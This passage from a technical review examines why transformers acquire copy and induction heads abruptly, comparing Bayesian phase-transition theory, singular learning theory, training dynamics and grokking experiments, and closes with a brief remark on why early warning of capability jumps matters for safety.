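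As before, $P$ is the number of training sequences, $V$ the number of distinct tokens, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $\chi$ the factor that sharpens the posterior. The first term in the brackets is the prior's penalty on the pattern, which is proportional to the square of the score gap.

The second term is the gain from predicting the targets better. In its last fraction, $\alpha^2$ measures the signal from the previous token, and $(1-\alpha)^2/(L-1)$ measures the interference from the other tokens in the average. The remaining term in the denominator comes from the noise and shrinks as the amount of data grows. The fraction is always below one, so the gain is bounded.

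For the experiments' settings ($L=25$, $V=5$, $\sigma^2=30$ and weight variances of one), $k$ is 0.96. The table shows both terms for 276 training sequences.

| Copy weight $\alpha$ | Score gap $\Delta$ | $\Delta^2$ | Cost | Gain | Cost minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.191 | −0.191 |
| 0.057 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.133 | 0.385 | −0.252 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.925 | 1.124 | −0.199 |
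| 0.19 | 1.73 | 2.99 | 2.870 | 3.119 | −0.249 |
| 0.5 | 3.18 | 10.10 | 9.707 | 6.521 | 3.186 |
| 0.9 | 5.38 | 28.89 | 27.770 | 7.164 | 20.606 |

The last column has two low points, near weights of 0.057 and 0.19, with a barrier between them. At a gap of zero, the gain has a slope but the penalty is flat, so the best nearby pattern gives the previous token slightly more weight. Widening the gap further soon adds more penalty than gain. But while $\alpha$ is small, $\alpha$ grows almost like $e^{\Delta}$ and the gain almost like $e^{2\Delta}$, so the gain eventually rises faster than the penalty. Once the previous token outweighs the interference, the gain levels off near its ceiling of 7.4, and the penalty again rises faster.

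### Why the best pattern jumps

More training sequences raise the gain but leave the penalty unchanged. According to this action, the second minimum appears at about 265 sequences and becomes as deep as the first at about 276, and the first disappears at about 297. The transition is first-order because the most probable pattern changes abruptly at about 276, while nearly uniform attention is still a local minimum.

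| Training sequences $P$ | Best weight on the previous token | Relative to any other token | Squared error per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2% | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 4.7% | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| 275 | 5.7% | 1.4 | 0.74 |
| 277 | 19% | 5.6 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 22% | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 27% | 9 | 0.20 |
| 800 | 36% | 14 | 0.09 |

Two additional sequences halve the predicted error, although the head still gives more than 80% of its attention to the wrong tokens. The small share on the correct token is enough because the wrong tokens are random and partly cancel out in the average, and larger output weights can amplify what is left. With linear attention, the previous token gets only 1.7 times the weight of any other token at 300 sequences. By 800 sequences the ratio is 16, slightly higher than with softmax, so softmax makes copying start earlier and more suddenly but doesn't always make the attention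 pattern sharper.

The sharpness of the jump depends on $\chi$. With $\chi=30$, as in the experiments, each additional sequence near the critical point multiplies the odds in favour of copying by about 90. The patterns at the top of the barrier are then about a billion times less probable than those at either minimum. With $\chi=1$, the patterns at the top would be about half as probable as those at either minimum, so the posterior would hardly separate into two regimes.

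If the vocabulary and the noise per position stay the same, the action has two minima only for sequences longer than about 16 tokens. For shorter sequences, the best copy weight grows quickly but continuously, because uniform attention already gives the previous token a noticeable share. The derivation assumes long sequences, so the exact threshold is uncertain. But the result suggests that softmax attention does not guarantee a first-order transition, and that 25 tokens is not far above the length at which one appears.

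### How much data the jump needs

Lavie and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the critical number of sequences when $L$ is large. With weight variances of one and a noise variance per position of $\bar\sigma^2=\sigma^2/L$, it is

$$P^*\approx\frac{L\,\bar\sigma^2}{4}\,\frac{V}{V-1}\,\ln^2 L\left[1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4(V-1)}{\ln^2L}}\right]$$

The squared logarithm comes from the penalty on the score gap. The formula is based on a copy weight of about $1/\sqrt L$ after the jump. At that weight, the signal from the previous token is about as strong as the interference from all the other tokens. This weight requires a score gap of about $\frac12\ln L$, and the penalty for that gap is $\frac14\ln^2L$. The factor $L$ in front appears only because the noise variance grows with the sequence length. If the total noise variance stayed fixed, $P^*$ would grow only as $\ln^2L$.

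The table compares this formula with $P_c$, the rough point at which copying takes over under linear attention, both with $\bar\sigma^2=1.2$.

| Sequence length | Vocabulary | Softmax, $P^*$ | Linear, $P_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 252 | 322 |
| 25 | 10 | 269 | 457 |
| 50 | 5 | 697 | 930 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 38,600 | 84,800 |

Lavie and colleagues summarize the difference as $L\ln^2L$ against $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$, a reduction by a factor of order $\sqrt{LV}$ if logarithms are ignored. The reduction is modest at the lengths they tested, increases slowly, and depends on a small vocabulary. When $V$ is much larger than $\ln^2L$, as in any language model, the square root in the formula dominates, and $P^*$ grows as $L\sqrt V\ln L$. The vocabulary then affects both kinds of attention equally, and the reduction is only by a factor of order $\sqrt L/\ln L$.

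For copying, the softmax affects how much data the network needs, but linear attention can also learn the task. A copy head always reads from the same relative position, so a fixed linear pattern is enough. Linear attention cannot learn some other tasks. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the output depends on one token at a random location. With unlimited data, softmax attention reached the lowest error any method could achieve, while linear attention did not. With limited data, softmax attention was no longer optimal but still consistently did better than linear attention.

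### Tests with trained networks

Lavie and colleagues compared the theory with trained networks, using 14 training set sizes from 1 to 800 sequences and ten networks per size. They first trained each network with Adam for up to 2,000 passes through the data, stopping early if the loss no longer improved. The batch size was 1,000, so every step used the whole training set.

They then continued training with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step of gradient descent:

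$$\theta_{t}=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\left(\gamma\,\theta_{t-1}+\nabla\mathcal L\right)+\sqrt{2T\eta}\;\zeta_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size, $\gamma$ for the weight decay, $\mathcal L$ for the squared error and $\zeta_t$ for fresh random numbers. If the steps are small, $T=2\sigma^2$ and the weight decay matches the prior, the process samples weights from the posterior when run long enough. Adam doesn't sample from the posterior. But when $\chi$ is large, the noise becomes negligible, and the most probable weights are those that minimize the squared error plus weight decay. Adam should therefore find the same pattern unless it gets stuck in a worse minimum.

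With softmax attention, both methods produced copy strengths close to the predicted values at every training-set size. The loss dropped abruptly near 300 training sequences, and all the Adam runs reached the best solution. The networks' attention matrices consisted almost entirely of uniform pooling plus the copy pattern, so one number described them almost completely.

Near the jump, the experiment tested training-set sizes of 250, 275 and 300. Lavie and colleagues say the two minima become equally deep near 300, but minimizing the action above gives 276, and their simplified version for long sequences gives about 280. All three values are compatible with the experiment because it tested no sizes between 275 and 300.

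These results do not test the theory's prediction that two minima coexist. Of the sizes tested, only 275 lies between 265 and 297, and at that size nearly uniform attention is still slightly better. At 300, the minimum near uniform attention has vanished, or almost vanished in the simplified version. A network that starts with nearly uniform attention therefore had little chance to get stuck at any size tested, which probably explains why every softmax run succeeded. A more direct test would be to train networks on about 285 sequences, starting some from uniform attention and others from the copy pattern, and see whether each group stays where it began.

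SGLD does not fill this gap. Each run began at the weights that Adam had found. In theory, its final distribution doesn't depend on the starting point, but if patterns on the barrier are a billion times less probable than those at the minima, a run of at most 15,000 passes is unlikely to cross it. The agreement between the two methods confirms that the solutions are stable under noise, but it is weaker evidence about which of two minima is more probable.

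With linear attention, the Adam runs ended in two clusters, one with a lower test loss. The linear action also has two copying solutions once there is enough data, and one is better. Lavie and colleagues kept only the runs in the lower-loss cluster. They selected runs by loss, not by attention pattern, so the selection did not build in the predicted values of $u$ and $c$. However, it means that the theory's agreement with Adam is for the best solution, not for what a typical run finds. SGLD needed no such selection in principle, but it deviated from the theory between about 300 and 600 sequences, where as much as a fifth of the attention pattern lay outside the two predicted directions.

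Lavie and colleagues also mapped the loss against the number of sequences for different sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. Each softmax map shows one sharp drop that follows the formula for $P^*$, while the linear attention maps show two boundaries that follow $P_u$ and $P_c$. These maps support the predicted scaling better than a single curve can, but the paper lists experimental settings only for $L=25$ and $V=5$, so it is unclear how many networks each point represents or whether runs were selected in the same way.

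### Attending by position or by meaning

An earlier model shows what a test of two coexisting minima can look like. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, trained a softmax layer on inputs of two tokens, each a random vector of dimension $d$. The target was a mixture of the two tokens, with weights given by

$$(1-\omega)\,\text{softmax}\left(\tfrac1d\,xq_*q_*^\top x^\top\right)+\omega A$$

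The two rows of $x$ are the tokens. The first part depends on the tokens' content along a hidden direction $q_*$, and the fixed matrix $A$ depends only on their positions. The network had a single trainable vector, $q$, in place of queries and keys. It could attend by meaning if $q$ aligned with the hidden direction, or by position if $q$ aligned with the position codes.

Both solutions are minima of the training loss. With few examples, the positional one has the lower loss. Above a critical number of examples, attention by meaning has the lower loss, and the network's error on new inputs drops noticeably. The critical number increases with $\omega$, because a more positional target makes the dependence on meaning harder to detect.

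Cui and colleagues checked this by starting gradient descent close to each solution, in networks with $d=1{,}000$. The runs stayed at different minima, and the difference between their losses changed sign about where the theory predicted. But starting near the semantic solution requires knowing the hidden direction in advance. From random starting weights, training with Adam sometimes reached one minimum, sometimes the other and sometimes neither, so knowing the best solution in this model is not enough to predict what training will find. As $d$ increased, runs reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one.

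In Cui and colleagues' theory, the critical number of examples is proportional to the dimension $d$, because the network has to find one direction among $d$. In Lavie and colleagues' theory, it doesn't depend on $d$, because the copy pattern links positions and contains no hidden direction. The competing solutions also differ, since in Lavie and colleagues' theory the copy head attends by position and its rival is uniform pooling. In both models, a softmax layer can have two separate good solutions, and more data can change which one is better. Cui and colleagues derived their result with methods from statistical physics that they expect can be justified but have not fully proved for this kind of loss.

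### How far the result extends beyond the model

The critical number of 276 sequences depends on strong regularization. It is proportional to the noise variance, so reducing that variance from 30 to 3 would move the jump to about 28 sequences. But the approximation behind the action holds only loosely at 30 and would not be justified at 3. The theory is therefore least reliable when regularization is weak, as it usually is in language model training.

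The theory also assumes that vectors have many more dimensions than the sequence has tokens, but language models often have more tokens in context than vector dimensions. Separate query and key matrices might then no longer give the same prior as the theory's single matrix, and the prior could favour patterns that need only a few directions in the query and key space. Copying would probably become less likely under the prior, since it needs a separate link for every position.

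The task rewards copying at every position, whereas a language model is not trained directly to retrieve the previous token. The task's tokens are also random. In ordinary text, nearby words are related, so attending to several recent tokens could be a useful intermediate solution. This might replace the single jump with smaller steps or a continuous change, but Lavie and colleagues leave structured text to future work.

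The network also has no causal mask. A mask would let early positions attend to only a few tokens. Because the two minima merge for short sequences, copying could become favourable at early positions before later ones, which might make the jump more gradual. Nobody has yet calculated this effect.

Finally, a single layer with one head can show how a copy head forms but not how an induction head affects it. Lavie and colleagues write down an action for several layers but do not solve it, and they name a two-layer transformer with a causal mask as the next step. They leave open whether the transition would still be first-order. Some evidence suggests that depth adds thresholds. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks of several attention layers with tied weights, and calculates the best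 possible performance and the performance of the best efficient algorithm known. It finds sharp thresholds in the amount of data needed to do better than random guessing, and the layers are learned one after another. The target is not an induction circuit, but if the same holds for one, the copy head and the induction head could each have a critical amount of data.

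## Does a jump with more data explain a jump in training time?

The Bayesian theory of the copy head predicts that as the amount of data grows, the attention pattern that softmax networks end with changes abruptly. It doesn't predict whether any one network reaches its pattern suddenly or gradually during training. Language models show a sudden drop in loss within one run, which is a change over training time rather than across amounts of data.

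In ordinary pretraining, a jump with more data could explain a jump in training time, because every step brings new text. If a model always had the best solution for the text it had seen so far, a jump in that solution would cause a jump in its loss. So the explanation depends on how closely training follows the best solution.

### What the link to weight decay implies

In an appendix, Lavie and colleagues connect the posterior to ordinary training. If a run of SGLD, the noisy gradient descent from their experiments, continues for long enough, the probability of finding it at the weights $\theta$ is proportional to

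$$\exp\left(-\frac1T\left[\mathcal L(\theta)+\frac\gamma2\|\theta\|^2\right]\right)$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the squared error on the training set, $\gamma$ the strength of the weight decay and $T$ the noise level. When $\chi$, the factor that sharpens the posterior, is very large, only gradient flow with weight decay remains, and the lowest point of the action corresponds to the lowest value of the sum in brackets.

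This explains why ordinary training can end at the predicted pattern, but it doesn't predict how long training takes. If the attention weights learned ten times more slowly, with their noise reduced to match, the formula and the final distribution would stay the same, but the plateau could be much longer. The formula also doesn't include the starting weights, although smaller ones keep training near a saddle point for longer, as in the network that Chen and colleagues studied in *Focus and Dilution*. Lavie and colleagues also point out that their networks' paths don't follow the slope of the action, because gradient descent moves the weights and not the attention pattern itself.

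The final pattern can differ too. Given unlimited time, a run with some noise visits each minimum in proportion to its posterior probability, while a run without noise stays in the first minimum it reaches. Lavie and colleagues therefore warn that the result can depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the time goes to infinity.

With 285 training sequences, for example, gradient flow that starts in the minimum near uniform attention stays there, even though the copy pattern is better. A noisy run would eventually cross the barrier between the two, but the wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height.

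The jump in the best solution could cause a plateau in training time in one situation. At about 297 sequences, the minimum near uniform attention disappears. Just above that number the slope there is still almost zero, so a run that passes through slows down. For gradient flow near a vanishing minimum, the general rule is

$$\text{delay}\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{P-297}}$$

where $P$ is the number of training sequences. A network trained on 301 sequences should then wait about twice as long at this point as one trained on 313. Comparing plateau lengths at such sizes would test the link directly, which Lavie and colleagues did not do.

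This delay shrinks as data become plentiful, but other plateaus remain. The gradient-descent theories of Zucchet and colleagues and of Muşat and colleagues average the loss over all possible inputs, which amounts to unlimited data. In their equations, the solution the network eventually learns is the best one from the first step, yet the network still takes a long time to reach it.

### Fit against complexity

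Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes more generally how a posterior changes with the amount of data. It applies to models such as neural networks, in which some changes to the weights don't affect the output. It measures a solution's complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set.

Take a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

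$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and in simple cases $m$ is 1. With one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$ near the minimum, the volume is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the minimum is flatter and $\lambda=1/4$. An ordinary minimum with $d$ weights, where the loss is quadratic in every direction, has $\lambda=d/2$. Redundant weights lower $\lambda$ below $d/2$, because a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$.

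The local free energy $F_n$ of a region is the negative logarithm of the posterior probability it contains after $n$ examples, up to a constant. Within the region, most of the probability lies at weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum, and their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. If $\ell$ is the loss per example at the minimum, this gives

$$F_n\approx n\,\ell+\lambda\ln n$$

plus smaller terms. A more complex solution with a lower loss wins once there is enough data. Suppose it lowers the loss by 0.01 but has a $\lambda$ that is higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, the gain in fit is 10 and the extra cost is 35, so the simpler solution is far more probable. With 10,000 examples, the gain is 100 and the cost 46. The balance tips at about 4,200 examples, and the odds go from 10 to 1 against the complex solution to 10 to 1 in its favour within about 500 examples.

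The copy-head theory has a similar trade-off, but the penalty comes from the prior's preference for small score weights. The theory omits the terms that reflect the volume of good weights, as these terms are small when $\chi$ is large. Singular learning theory includes the volume and treats the prior's contribution as a constant. Evidence for one theory therefore supports the other only indirectly.

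### When the posterior jumps and training does not

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of jump in a network small enough to analyze. The network compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs the six. Only one of the six is nonzero in each example. The network's weights assign each input an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

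| Solution | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The hexagon's coefficient is 1.5 higher because the hexagon fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds one half. The free energy formula predicts that the posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700 examples.

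They then trained the network with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values of particular polygons. But no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior already favours the hexagon at 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transition need not be related. A barrier may separate the pentagon and hexagon solutions, or they may be far apart.

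"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes a weaker link, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis". It says that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also shifts from the first to the second at some amount of data. The paper's analysis supports this for all the observed transitions except two, where it was inconclusive. If the hypothesis holds, the posterior can help predict which solutions training passes through and in what order.

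A jump with more data cannot explain when the transitions happen during training. Each run used the same 1,000 examples from start to finish, so the posterior never changed, yet the network went through several transitions. The plateaus in these runs must come from the way gradient descent moves between solutions.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the local learning coefficient of a language model that forms an induction circuit. The model has two attention-only layers and about 3 million parameters, and they trained it on part of the Pile. At each checkpoint, they sampled weights close to the current ones and measured how much the loss rose on average. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate of the coefficient. They split training into stages at the points where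 this estimate briefly stopped changing, then tried to identify what the model had learned in each stage.

| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Starts using positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop and in-context learning improves |
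| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Runs with other random starting weights gave similar stages. The stages overlap more than the table suggests. Some first-layer heads began attending to the previous token in the second stage, and the two that joined the circuit kept improving through the fourth. The heads that later became the copy and induction heads also began to read and write the same directions in the second stage, before their attention patterns showed it.

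This order fits the idea that copy heads have uses of their own. Hoogland and colleagues note that, in the second stage, previous-token heads may already help predict common phrases.

The third stage is a problem for the Bayesian explanation. The estimated learning coefficient falls while the copy heads develop, whereas the standard transition in singular learning theory is to a solution with lower loss and higher complexity. A solution with lower loss and lower complexity has lower free energy at every $n$, ignoring smaller terms. It would then be preferred even with little data, so something else would have to explain why it appears late. Hoogland and colleagues say that current theory does not account for such stages and suggest that interactions between heads may be involved.

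The estimate could also mislead. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum, and a model in mid-training is rarely at one. Hoogland and colleagues found stable estimates throughout the run, but it is less clear what these measure away from a minimum. They describe the link between Bayesian learning and training as an analogy, and leave it to future work to show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model.

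### Treating training steps as data

A third approach applies Bayesian reasoning to the training run. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) treat each training step as new evidence about which strategy a network should use. They trained transformers on mixtures of a limited number of tasks. In the simplest case, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The network can use a memorizing strategy, working out which training urn it is seeing, or a generalizing strategy, counting the colours drawn so far, which also works for new urns.

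With $N$ training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}(L_G-L_M)-\ln2\,\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

$L_G$ and $L_M$ are the losses of the generalizing and memorizing strategies on the training tasks. $K_G$ and $K_M$ are their complexities, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. Memorizing usually has the lower loss but requires a description of every urn, so the network generalizes first and memorizes later. The power $1-\alpha$ makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps, which is consistent with the observation that loss falls as a power of the amount of training.

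The model predicts the network's output by averaging the two strategies, giving memorizing a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. The model predicted the networks' outputs closely, including under conditions not used for fitting. In a linear regression task, it explained 97% of the variation on average. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorizing takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

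The predicted change is rapid but smooth. The weight on memorizing goes from 10% to 90% as $\eta$ rises from −2.2 to 2.2. If the complexity term is 44 and $\alpha$ is one half, this happens between about 90% and 110% of the number of steps at which the odds are even. If the term is 4.4, the change lasts from 25% to 225% of that number. A large difference in complexity can therefore make a crossover look abrupt. The odds here describe how a single network blends two strategies, whereas in the copy-head theory they describe which of two patterns a network has near the jump.

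This is the closest match between a Bayesian formula and a training run, but the formula applies too late in training to explain induction heads. Wurgaft and colleagues use it only once the two strategies describe the network better than simpler ones, such as always predicting the average. The sudden formation of a circuit that learns from context would come before that point. They also estimate the formula's learning speed from the runs, through $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, instead of deriving it from gradient descent.

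*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using the local learning coefficient. Its transformers also began with a general solution and later specialized in the training tasks. The paper attributes this shift to a changing balance between loss and complexity.

Gibson and colleagues found that memorization and induction compete during training, and that slowing the learning of previous-token attention changed which one prevailed. The slowdown did not change either strategy's loss or the code needed to write it, which suggests that fit and complexity are not enough to explain which strategy a transformer learns.

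### Testing the link in both directions

A sudden drop in a training curve is not good evidence of a first-order jump in the posterior. For linear attention, the Bayesian theory predicts a gradual change, with a continuous transition to pooling and then a crossover to copying, yet Gopalani and Hu's one-layer network with linear attention learned abruptly. They used no weight decay, so nothing in their setup corresponds to the penalty that holds copying back in the theory. Their task and network differ from those of Lavie and colleagues, so the result doesn't refute the theory's prediction about data.

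Inference in the other direction is also unreliable. Muşat and colleagues proved that the induction circuit forms in a time proportional to the square of the context length. Lavie and colleagues correctly object that such a result cannot distinguish a true transition from a crossover, because both can have a well-defined timescale. For a context of length $N$, one quantity might follow $1-e^{-t/N^2}$ and change gradually over a time of order $N^2$. Another might stay near zero until $t=N^2$ and then rise within a time of order $N$. Both formation times scale as $N^2$, but only the second change gets sharper relative to its formation time as $N$ grows.

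Lavie and colleagues also describe the network in this theorem as a simplified linear transformer, but Muşat and colleagues use a softmax in both attention layers. This matters because Lavie and colleagues match the theorem's two timescales to the pooling and copying stages in their own work, and only their linear network has these as separate stages. A softmax network pools from the start. In the theorem, the output weight develops first, learning to use the pooled average while the attention has hardly changed.

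The equations behind the theorem determine how sharp the change is, which the theorem's timescale does not. The final stretch runs from the moment the copy head gives the right item 10% of its attention until the induction head gives the right label half of its own. It takes up roughly 12% of the total time with 16 pairs in the context, but only about 0.6% with 160 pairs. The change therefore approaches a step as the context grows, if time is measured in units of the total wait. This would be a true transition in training time, like the one that Sagitova and colleagues conjecture for specializing heads. It still would not be the first-order transition of the Bayesian theory, because these equations have no competing minimum for the network to leave, and the loss falls throughout, though at first too slowly to notice.

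## Grokking, and whether sudden learning gives warning

A network can also improve suddenly on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Researchers call this grokking and often compare it with the formation of induction heads. In both cases, the loss curve stays flat and then drops, and parts of the final circuit can develop while the curve is still flat. If researchers could measure that development, they might be able to predict a sudden improvement.

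### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small two-layer transformers to complete tables of mathematical operations. One task was division modulo 97, with each number presented as an unrelated symbol. The network trained on half of all possible equations and learned nearly all of them within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to reach the same accuracy.

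Models take longer to generalize when they have less training data. When a model learned to combine permutations from 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose closer together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network treats numbers as angles on a circle and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

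$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct. A single frequency $k$ separates the candidates poorly. At $k=14$, for example, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. The same wrong answer gets −0.990 at $k=35$, so adding the two waves rules it out. This network used five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues then tracked the circuit through training with two measures. The excluded loss is the training loss after removing the five frequencies from the output, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. The restricted loss is the loss with only those frequencies kept, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone.

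| Epochs | Training and test loss | What the two measures show |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The network memorizes and does not use the circuit |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling and the weights shrink sharply |

The network has therefore built most of the circuit before its performance on new pairs improves. The test loss drops when weight decay removes the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the circuit's output.

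### Which parts of grokking apply to induction heads

An experiment in the same paper connects grokking to induction heads. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to predict the repeated tokens in random sequences where one stretch of tokens occurs twice. When every step used new sequences, the loss dropped sharply as induction heads formed, and the training and test losses stayed the same throughout. When training reused the same 512 sequences, there was still a sharp drop, but the test loss separated from the training loss first. Limited data therefore produced the gap that defines grokking, but the circuit formed suddenly even without that limit. The language models that Olsson and colleagues studied never saw a text twice, so they resemble the version with new sequences.

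Weight decay also plays a different part. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked modular addition only with some form of regularization, though dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay. Weight decay isn't strictly necessary, since Power and colleagues' million-step run had none. Nanda and colleagues suggest that optimizer instabilities may act as regularization in such runs. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traces grokking to the size of the weights. As the weights get larger, the training loss falls and then stays low, while the test loss falls and then rises again. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights have shrunk enough for it to generalize.

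A loss plateau on new data requires none of this, and Gopalani and Hu observed one without weight decay. In the Bayesian theory of the copy head, the prior even has the opposite effect to weight decay in modular addition. The prior delays the copy head by penalizing the large score gap that copying requires, whereas weight decay favours the general circuit because memorizing takes larger weights.

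The strongest similarity is that in both cases the circuit grows before performance improves, though the growth stays hidden for different reasons. In the later part of circuit formation, the modular addition network has a largely working circuit, but memorized answers mask it. During an induction plateau on new data, the circuit is still too weak to work. Nanda and colleagues point out that in their random sequences neither the copy head nor the induction head is useful alone. They speculated that the circuit can start to form because even an untrained head that attends evenly passes on a little information about the previous token. Muşat and colleagues later showed this process with equations for a simplified transformer.

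### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, used Bayesian methods closely related to those of the copy-head theory, which Ringel also helped to write. In their main example, the network has one hidden layer of $N$ neurons and receives $d$ random numbers. The target depends on a single hidden direction in the input, through a large linear term and a smaller cubic one. The order parameter $\Phi$ is a neuron's overlap with that direction. With the weight variance they used in their experiments, the action for one neuron simplifies to

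$$S(\Phi)=d\left[\Phi^2-\frac u\pi\,\frac{\Phi^2}{1+\Phi^2}\left(b-c\,\frac{\Phi^2}{1+\Phi^2}\right)^2\right],\qquad u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4dN}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $\sigma_a^2/N$ is the prior variance of each output weight. The numbers $b$ and $c$ are the parts of the linear and cubic terms that the network has not yet learned.

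As with the copy head, the prior's penalty grows with the square of the order parameter, while the data provide a gain. In the experiments, $b$ is positive and $c$ is negative, so the last bracket grows with the overlap and the gain accelerates. This acceleration, which comes from the exponential in the softmax for the copy head, can create a second minimum far from zero. The data and noise again enter only through the ratio $n/\sigma^2$.

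The theory predicts a transition at $u\approx30.2$, which corresponds to a noise variance of 0.18 with 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 neurons. Trained networks began to learn the cubic term at about that value, and the change became sharper when Rubin and colleagues scaled up the networks and the data together.

At first, only some of the neurons jump into alignment with the hidden direction. This shrinks the remaining error, so aligning the others would reduce it by less. Aligned and unaligned neurons therefore coexist over a range of noise levels, as droplets coexist with vapour. In a version for modular addition with 401 numbers, the calculated range runs from a noise variance of 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error falls by only about 30% across it.

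In an attention layer with many heads, some heads might switch to copying while the rest keep pooling. The loss would then fall gradually even though each head changes abruptly. Lavie and colleagues analysed only one head, so it is unknown whether the jump in the loss they found would also occur with many heads.

The theory explains sudden feature learning better than it explains the delay in grokking. Its approximation removes the difference between training and test performance, and the modular addition version trains on every possible pair, leaving no unseen examples. Rubin and colleagues show separately that this difference does appear in networks trained on limited data. Both theories describe fully trained networks under various conditions, so neither predicts how long a run takes to generalize.

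### Do language models "grok" to copy?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, argue that copying in language models is a form of grokking. They trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens of text. Its training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but its accuracy on a copying test stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion.

Each test prompt joined 50 random sequences, averaging 18 tokens, then repeated the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to produce the six tokens that followed, and an answer counted only if all six were correct. This all-or-nothing scoring could explain some of the surge. If errors are independent, raising the accuracy per token from 50% to 90% raises the pass rate from 1.6% to 53%.

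The delay also differs from the one that defines grokking. Power and colleagues compared performance on seen and unseen examples of the same task, whereas Lv and colleagues compared loss on ordinary text with accuracy on random strings. A model can predict ordinary text fairly well without being able to find one random sequence among 50. Lv and colleagues report in their discussion that the in-context learning score used by Olsson and colleagues had already levelled off after about 4,000 steps, or 1.85 billion tokens, which is early enough to match the usual window for induction heads. The later surge probably reflects more precise copying over long contexts.

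Lv and colleagues' other evidence is mixed. Models with half or twice the batch size learned to copy after about the same number of steps, roughly 38,000, although they had seen different amounts of text. They compare this to work in which the amount of data did not affect the speed of grokking, but the amount of data had a large effect in Power and colleagues' experiments. Dropout in the attention layers brought the surge forward from 15 to 10 billion tokens, and weight decay improved the final accuracy. Both are forms of regularization, which can help for many reasons, so these results don't show that the model first memorized its training text and then generalized.

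### Warning as the amount of data grows

Lavie and colleagues say that warning matters for safety because models that acquire capabilities without any prior signal may move abruptly between risk classes, leaving no chance to prepare. The idea of risk classes comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, an AI company.

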